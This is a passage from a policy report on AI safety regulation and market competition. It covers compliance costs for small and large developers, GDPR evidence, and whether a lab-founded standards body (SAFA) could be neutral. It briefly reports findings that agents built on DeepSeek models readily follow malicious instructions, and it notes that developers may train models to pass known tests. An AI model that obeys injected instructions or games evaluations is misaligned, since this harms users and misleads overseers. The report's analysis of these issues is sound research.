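| Tests and documentation | €10.8 million | €0.65 million |
| Total | €11.2 million | €0.98 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| Share if the true cost is five times higher | 0.14% | 25% |

As a share of revenue, the small developer's compliance costs are about 175 times as large as the larger developer's. None of these costs depends on how many customers a model has, so a uniform rule can raise rivals' costs more than the leader's. The Future Society left out some costs that do grow with the number of users, such as monitoring for misuse and reporting incidents. Including them would narrow the difference a little.

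A start-up whose investors expect years of losses could probably absorb compliance costs of 4.9 per cent of revenue, but a cost of 25 per cent might well determine whether it trains the model.

### Who gets relief, and who is covered

California's revenue test mostly prevents compliance costs from keeping competitors out. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) added a threshold of $100 million in yearly revenue to SB 53, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law raises the threshold to $500 million and counts the revenue of affiliated companies, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains, so it still applies to a small lab inside a large group. For a company just above the threshold, a compliance cost of $281,000 is less than 0.06 per cent of revenue.

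Smaller developers must still publish basic information about each very large model, including its release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Most companies would publish that anyway. New York adopted the same $500 million test in place of thresholds based on the cost of computing, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

Few companies meet even the computing test. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cites a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that about ten models will use at least 10^26 operations by 2026. Several will come from the same developers, so most of the leading labs' competitors fall outside the American laws altogether.

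European relief is broader but helps a small company with a very capable model less. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act extend several concessions for small firms to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists simpler documentation, more proportionate quality management, lower caps on penalties and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under supervision. But Your AI Reference notes that the amendments don't change the main duties on general-purpose models. The EU code lets small developers write shorter reports, but this doesn't reduce the cost of testing, which is more than 60 per cent of the small developer's bill in the example.

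The savings for mid-caps are also modest. The European Commission expected simpler documentation to save each affected company about €2,000, or €2.5 million a year across 1,250 companies. But its own assumptions imply only about 520 companies and savings of roughly €1 million. It started with 38,000 mid-caps and assumed that 41 per cent use AI, that a third of those develop it and that the Act's requirements affect a tenth of the developers. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and the criticism is fair for this figure.

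### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measurements of how a European technology law affects competition come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because the AI rules are so new. Since 25 May 2018, the GDPR has restricted how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue for violations.

Websites depend on outside vendors for services such as advertising, video and audience measurement. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded at intervals during 2018 which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used, visiting the sites through a connection that appeared to be in France. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 per cent, and concentration in the vendor market had risen by 17 per cent. Most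 of the fall came within two days of the date the law took effect, which makes other explanations unlikely.

Large vendors can gain market share while losing customers if small vendors lose a larger fraction of theirs. Suppose one vendor has 50 of 100 contracts and many small vendors share the rest. If the large vendor loses 2 contracts and the small ones lose 13 in total, the large vendor's share rises from 50 to about 56 per cent. In the study, Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration.

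Both effects had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, vendor use was still 6 per cent lower than before the law and concentration 6.3 per cent higher. The overall figures could have recovered even if small vendors still found compliance expensive. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which could hide a lasting loss.

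The effect on mobile apps was much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 per cent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so the losses weren't limited to apps that nobody wanted.

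Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps. This is a projection, since their data stop 17 months after the law took effect.

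The study had no good comparison group, because the privacy law applies to any app with European users, wherever its developer is based. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may explain part of the fall. The developers' answers make it hard to believe that the law had no effect, but the 47 per cent estimate is less certain than it looks.

### Why AI may be different

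Apps are cheap to make, and many earn almost nothing. A developer whose app brings in €300 a year will withdraw it rather than spend a week on compliance, but a company that has spent millions of euros training a model won't abandon it over a cost of 2 per cent. The GDPR also reduced revenue, because it restricted targeted advertising. In the German survey, 38 per cent of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. AI safety rules don't usually stop a developer from charging its customers. The GDPR also covers companies of almost every size, while the strictest AI rules cover only a few companies.

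The effect on website vendors could carry over more easily, because websites chose which vendors to drop and may have kept the large ones partly to limit their own legal risk. AI developers' customers could favor large suppliers for the same reason. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that hospitals, banks and public bodies want documented handling of their data and a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong. Customers can still refuse to buy from small developers that the law exempts. If they start asking every supplier for the kind of safety framework that California requires of large developers, an exempt company may have to write one anyway.

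### Signs of exclusion in the AI market

Some companies have kept models out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, compares release dates there with those in the United States. It covers 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026, according to EU Tech Loop's *Study*. Euronews (2026) reported that developers delayed or withheld at least 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain, and that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases.

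However, the main regulatory obstacle was data protection rather than AI safety. Meta, one of the largest companies, had the highest rate, delaying or withholding 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that in 2024 the company kept models that handle images as well as text out of Europe, blaming privacy rules it called unpredictable. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a developer had delayed or withheld from either market, though it did find that American export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model. But a study of released models can't detect a start-up that gave up before releasing anything.

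Refusals to sign the EU code are also weak evidence that compliance costs keep competitors out. Meta and xAI could easily afford to comply with the parts they rejected, and far smaller companies, such as Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, signed. Few if any model developers seem to have publicly blamed AI safety rules for closing down or leaving a market. That could change, since the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026.

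Use of open-weight models has grown very quickly. Taboga analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 per cent of it in January 2026 and 23 per cent in July. Their traffic nearly tripled, but traffic to other models grew much faster. OpenRouter attracts customers who can switch models easily, so the four companies' share of the whole market is probably higher.

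Open models have also come close to the leading labs' models in quality. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model capability when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. By August, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models on Hugging Face, as Xu and colleagues note in their study of openness.

This is good evidence that nobody has shut open-weight models out of the market, but it doesn't show that open developers can bear the cost of the rules. Much of the growth came before European enforcement began, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, reports that investigations in 13 jurisdictions followed DeepSeek's launch in January 2025. Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about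 $300 million in June 2026, so the company is probably too small to fall under California's main duties. A European company such as Mistral, which regulators can easily reach, would be a better test than DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Governments have excluded some open-weight developers more directly. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. Both governments were worried about security and Chinese access to data, and no safety standard was involved. A developer could lose government customers because of such restrictions, however much it spent on compliance.

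### The cost of computing

Computing is a much higher barrier than compliance for anyone who wants to train a leading model. Taboga cites estimates of $79 million for the computing to train GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 for about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. According to The Future Society's figures, the chips and other hardware for a model trained with 10^25 operations cost nearly 200 times as much as complying with the rules.

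Developers also need computing power to serve their customers. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. The leading labs have other advantages that have little to do with safety law, including products already built into customers' work and data from millions of conversations. If a small competitor fails, any of these may be the reason, rather than compliance costs.

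Cheaper computing would make compliance costs matter more. If the price of a run of 10^25 operations fell from $14 million to $1.4 million while compliance still cost about €1 million, the two costs would be nearly equal. Many more small companies could then afford to cross the European threshold. Regulators could spare them the compliance cost by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test like California's.

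### Data that would show foreclosure

One sign that compliance costs deter competitors would be developers stopping just short of a threshold. If 16 models used slightly fewer than 10^25 operations and only 4 used slightly more, when about 10 would normally fall on each side, the duties are probably deterring companies from training larger models. The same test would work for revenue just under $500 million, though some companies might stay below that threshold without limiting their growth, by moving sales into the next year.

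Release dates could show whether the rules hurt small developers more than large ones. Suppose that before August 2026 large and small developers each released 80 per cent of their models in Europe within a month of the American release, and that a year later the share had fallen to 78 per cent for large developers and 60 per cent for small ones. The fall would be 18 percentage points greater for small developers. If the share had not fallen among small developers that the rules don't cover, the rules would be the most likely cause of the difference.

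Evidence that the rules burden small companies would not show that those rules exclude a particular design. To test for that, researchers would need to compare open and closed developers of similar size. The AI Office could help by publishing how long it takes to accept a developer's own method of compliance and how much the developer spent on it, alongside the same figures for companies that follow the code. Cloud companies and public buyers could record how often they reject a model because it lacks a particular safeguard.

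There may be too few covered developers, especially in California, for statistics to show whether compliance costs keep competitors out. Researchers would then have to rely on individual cases, as the courts did with boilers and conduit. The most useful case would be a developer that had the money and computing power to release a model and could show the model was safe, but kept it off the market because the rules were written for a different design.

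## Whether a standards body founded by the leading labs could be neutral

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a body that would write a safety standard for AI. Even developers that no AI law covers might have to meet the standard if hospitals, banks and cloud companies asked for it, which would give the body considerable power over the market. It would be modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, which has a federal supervisor, but the labs' body reportedly would not have one. It could still be neutral, meaning that it would approve equally safe designs on equal terms, but this would take safeguards that the labs have not announced.

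### From a supervised body to a private one

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test the most capable models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the labs would fund the body, and that it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates brokerage firms under government supervision. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, quotes his explanation that the money should "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need top specialists and a lot of computing power.

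Within a week, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). White House officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order lacked support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be right, since Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves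 before the government did anything more.

According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September The Information reported that the companies intended to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027, without government oversight.

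Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but thought it left questions open. One such question is who decides which auditors count as independent. Deciding that is one of the jobs the labs have in mind for SAFA, which does not appear to have opened by early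 December 2026.

### What the labs have planned

As proposed, SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

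Nobody has published SAFA's budget, funding sources or enforcement powers. The labs have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan to run it (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Other names under discussion include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the group had not contacted everyone on its list. Respected leaders would help, but their independence would also depend on who could dismiss them.

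SAFA's neutrality may depend more on which models it assesses than on its choice of chief executive. SAFA would set its own criteria for a "frontier" model. The working group expects Meta and many open-weight developers to fall outside the first round, and to come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. They would avoid the cost of early tests, but they could also have no say when the founders write those tests.

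Suppose SAFA's first test, in 2027, measures how quickly a developer can cut off an abusive customer. The three founders pass, auditors learn the test, and banks begin to ask for the certificate. An open-weight developer whose model reaches the threshold in 2028 can't pass, because it doesn't control its users' access. To accommodate it, auditors and banks would have to change procedures they already use.

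### How FINRA works

FINRA dates from 2007, but Congress has allowed brokers to regulate themselves under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) since 1938. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules.

FINRA has to file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them, takes comments, and approves them only if they are consistent with securities law. Some routine changes take effect at once, but the SEC can suspend them. The law forbids any rule that burdens competition more than the law's purposes require. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself or remove FINRA's officers.

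| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that serve the public | Undecided |
| New rules | SEC review, usually with public comment first | No government review |
| Competition | No unnecessary burden allowed | No such duty announced |
| Appeals | Within FINRA, then to the SEC and a federal court | None announced |
| Funding | Mostly compulsory fees | Not announced |
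| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, once served its largest members at other people's expense, even though the SEC supervised it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in most of the large Nasdaq stocks they studied almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had neglected to police the dealers' conduct. Meanwhile the association had gone after small firms whose rapid electronic trading cut into the dealers' profits.

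The SEC made the association give outsiders at least half the seats on its board and spend an extra $100 million on supervision and enforcement. So a self-regulator can be biased against an unusual way of doing business for years, even when a federal agency oversees it. The SEC could eventually investigate and order changes, but no agency would have that power over SAFA.

A private standard can already get a limited form of this supervision. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards with annual independent examinations and public reports, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The SEC must review an exchange's rules much as it reviews FINRA's. But listing rules bind only companies that choose to list on the exchange.

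### What the antitrust bill would exempt

The main bill that would give the labs an antitrust exemption is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The legislative record in AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction on 23 July.

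The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct. Companies could share information or provide help relating to a listed AI security risk, if they did so in good faith and only to deal with that risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use or development of AI to reduce such risks, if they first told the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and what they proposed to restrict. The listed risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, AI that its overseers can't control, and the theft of American models by hostile countries.

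The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, an earlier version that Representative Bob Latta offered in June, was narrower than the Senate bill. It covered exchanges of information to coordinate strategies for delay, while the Senate bill covers the agreements themselves.

The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose, and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action served any other purpose. They would not need the Justice Department's approval, and their notices would stay secret. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their case, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. If they proved their case, harm to competition alone would not be enough to stop them.

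The bill doesn't mention standards or certification. SAFA could publish a test without an exemption, since antitrust law already permits ordinary standard-setting. The bill would probably exempt an agreement among SAFA's members to hold back models that failed the test.

It is less clear whether the bill exempts an agreement directed at an outsider. Suppose several cloud companies agree not to host any open-weight model that SAFA has not certified, arguing that users could retrain such a model to help make weapons. The exemption for agreements covers limits on "artificial intelligence" in general, not just on the companies' own models. Another clause rules out boycotts, price-fixing and monopolisation, but it applies only to the sharing of information. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists boycotts among the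 things that stay illegal without distinguishing between agreements and information sharing.

A court might well reject the cloud companies' defence if they also stood to gain commercially. But the sponsors could settle the matter by limiting agreements to the signatories' own models and applying the boycott clause to both exemptions.

### The founders' case and the objections

The labs' best argument is that no public body is ready to do the work. Law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems can't reliably detect the risks of highly capable models or judge the labs' safeguards (paper abstract in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The White House also told the three companies to reach agreement first, so blaming them for proceeding without a supervisor is a little unfair.

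Cooperation could also relieve the pressure to release models before they are ready. According to an article in the online law journal Just Security, fear of antitrust suits is a central reason developers don't cooperate on security risks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, similarly argues for adapting antitrust policy to joint testing and information sharing while keeping its core principles.

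Some people who want independent standards want to keep the White House out of setting them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, proposes independent standard-setting and auditing, and observes that the companies already have internal safety systems. Such a system would protect the standards from a president who wanted to favour one company, but not from the companies themselves. An independent body would still need somebody other than the labs to appoint its board.

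The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts only a narrow role for self-regulators. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that they can't replace public oversight. Brookings is milder, arguing that governments should accept the labs' offer of shared standards but make it enforceable. The antitrust writers Hanley and Rao object to the exemption itself, which they consider a ruse.

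Open-weight developers have reason to worry about access as well as oversight. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the leading labs of forming a cartel, and 李 reports wider industry concern that SAFA could become a barrier to entry. Zuckerberg's opposition is weaker evidence of this concern because he has questioned new AI regulation in general. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' existing trade body, complained instead that founding an organisation can be a way to answer public concern without solving the problem.

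Congress could later require developers to join SAFA, but the Constitution would probably require a public supervisor. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages for everyone else. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which a federal commission had the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. So a compulsory SAFA would have to look more like Hassabis's original proposal.

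As the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July, the success of a FINRA-style regulator depends on the details of its design. Other industries have tried most of the safeguards people might propose for SAFA, with mixed results.

### Balanced membership and appeals

Balanced membership stops any one group from outvoting the rest. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits many of the country's standards bodies, normally allows no single interest more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. It also requires an appeals process. FINRA reserves board seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, and its public members outnumber those from the industry.

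These limits have to cover every stage of a decision, because in the conduit case the steel companies got around a balanced panel by packing the annual meeting. SAFA would also have to count open-weight and closed developers as separate interests, or closed developers could fill every industry seat.

Suppose a 12-member committee has four closed developers, two open ones, two business customers and four independent experts, and needs nine votes to approve a text. The closed developers need five other votes to pass a clause, but they can block any change by themselves. A balanced committee can therefore keep out a biased clause more easily than it can remove one already in the text.

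An appeal can deal with that problem if its judges come from outside the body and decide quickly. Hydrolevel, the maker of boiler cutoffs, waited about a year for a correction and never regained its customers' trust. Balance and appeals both take up members' time, which burdens small developers more than large ones.

### Performance standards

A performance standard prevents the most direct kind of bias, a clause that requires the founders' own method. Performance standards have worked well for child-resistant packaging, but their value depends on how well their tests measure safety.

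American car safety rules provide a warning. In the 1980s the government began requiring cars to protect people automatically in a crash, and tested this with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. Carmakers could choose their method, and many eventually used powerful airbags. The airbags saved many lives, but in the 1990s they also killed dozens of children and small adults, who sat too close or were too light for the force. Regulators then changed the tests and added dummies of other sizes.

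SAFA could make a similar mistake if it tested only the kinds of misuse that its founders see on their own servers. It would need separate tests for models that users can retrain, and it would need to replace its questions regularly, because developers may train their models to pass a known test. These tests cost far more than checking whether a company has installed a filter.

### A right to show equivalent safety

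If a standard does name a method, an equivalence clause stops that method from becoming compulsory. American building codes have long had such clauses. The developers of Framework, a 12-storey timber tower planned for Portland, Oregon, used one because the code did not allow wooden buildings that tall. They had to show that the structure would withstand fires and earthquakes. A $1.5 million prize from the Department of Agriculture and the timber industry helped pay for the tests.

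Framework received its permit in 2017, but the developers shelved it the next year because costs had risen and funding fell short. Research on timber buildings, including tests like theirs, still helped to change the main American model code, which has allowed them to reach 18 storeys since 2021. The clause worked, though the people who went first paid for evidence that others could use.

SAFA could share this cost by paying for the first test of any new safeguard. It could also give assessors a deadline, perhaps 60 days, and publish each method it accepted so that the next developer didn't have to start again. The main danger is that hurried assessors would approve a method that is less safe than the usual one.

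### Public funding of independent experts

Experts may hesitate to rule against the companies that pay them. Suppose SAFA spends $200 million a year and each of the three founders contributes $60 million. If one leaves after an unwelcome decision, SAFA loses 30 per cent of its budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

The United States made this change in accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed. The Financial Accounting Standards Board had relied partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and other businesses, which Congress replaced in 2002 with a compulsory fee on listed companies. Donors could no longer threaten to stop paying, but political pressure continued. In April 2009, weeks after members of Congress had demanded relief for the banks, the board relaxed its guidance on how to value assets in inactive markets.

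Only a legislature can impose a levy. Without a levy, the labs could pay several years of funding in advance and give up the right to take it back. Public money can also help outsiders take part. The EU helps fund the consumer association and the three other non-voting organisations on its AI standards committee. Funding lets them notice a biased clause and argue against it, but the voting members can ignore them.

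### Government test centres

A public test centre prevents the labs from being the only source of evidence about their own models. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse overall than leading American ones, and that agents built on them were much more likely to follow malicious instructions. CAISI could run the open weights on its own machines, so it didn't need DeepSeek's permission.

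However, the Commerce Secretary used the results to promote American AI. A government laboratory may be neutral between OpenAI and Mistral but still be under pressure to find fault with a Chinese competitor. CAISI has also had unstable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*).

Britain's AI Security Institute has three years' experience of testing advanced models. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop best practice with developers and others. This work could later inform formal standards, though the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements. The post names the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, as a partner. If leading developers supplied most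 of the practices, a public institute could end up using its authority to spread their methods.

OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI, which suggests that at least one of SAFA's founders doesn't see a private body as a substitute for public testing. A test centre needs costly staff, computing power and secure access to unreleased models. Such a centre would help neutrality most by testing outsiders' safeguards as readily as those of SAFA's members.

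### Publicly written specifications

If officials write the specification, no company controls the first draft. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a federal regulator set standards using industry practice, the government's own analysis and independent research.

Cryptography offers the most encouraging precedent. In 1997 NIST announced an open competition for a new encryption standard. It received 15 acceptable designs, published them and invited everyone to look for weaknesses. Designs from IBM and RSA, both leading companies in the field, were among the five finalists, but NIST chose one by two Belgian researchers, which is still used worldwide. The competition took nearly five years, however, and judging AI safeguards is harder because a safeguard can work for one model and fail for another.

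Public bodies can also produce flawed standards or deliver them late. In 2006 NIST approved a method for generating random numbers that the National Security Agency had promoted. Researchers soon pointed out that it could contain a back door, but NIST withdrew it only after leaked documents strengthened that suspicion in 2013. The European Commission adopted its common specifications for certain cosmetic devices, such as coloured contact lenses, in December 2022, two and a half years after the original deadline.

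Private drafters can make their texts easier to use while keeping control of them. Free access to the open specifications that OpenAI backs would help outsiders comply, but someone would still have to choose the criteria.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date helps prevent lock-in, because supporters of a standard have to defend it again instead of waiting for critics to overturn it. ANSI expects the bodies it accredits to review each standard at least every five years, and a standard that nobody renews lapses after ten. But a committee can renew an old standard unchanged, so the expiry date guarantees only a review.

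In 1985, the European Commission granted carmakers a ten-year exemption that let them control sales and repairs, one of Gomez's precedents. The Commission renewed it with some changes in 1995 and replaced it in 2002 with stricter rules that opened repair work to more competitors. The expiry dates gave the Commission two chances to reconsider, but opponents still needed 17 years to get most of what they wanted. An AI standard would need to expire much sooner, perhaps after 18 months.

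If standards expire often, companies may put off spending on a safeguard that the next version could drop. ARI proposes that standards should never fall below a level already set. SAFA could combine this rule with expiry by making the required level of safety permanent and letting the list of approved methods expire.

### Antitrust liability

The prospect of damages discourages members from packing a vote, as the steel companies did, or using an official position against a competitor, as the boiler-code officials did. But suing for damages is slow. Hydrolevel was out of business before its case came to trial, and a small AI developer might not survive long enough to sue.

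Companies may avoid legitimate cooperation because they fear an antitrust lawsuit. Congress addressed this in 2004 with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. Standards bodies are still subject to antitrust law, but one that has notified the authorities and loses a case pays only the actual damages instead of three times that amount. To qualify, it must have open, balanced procedures and an appeals process. Companies that take part in the body don't get this protection.

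That law gives a standards body a reason to treat outsiders fairly, which the Banks–Schiff bill doesn't. SAFA could also use an existing procedure to ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed rule, and the department would reply in a public letter. Companies can't rely on such a letter indefinitely. In 2015 the department cleared a patent policy of the engineering association IEEE, but in 2020, under a different administration, it criticised the policy and withdrew part of its support.
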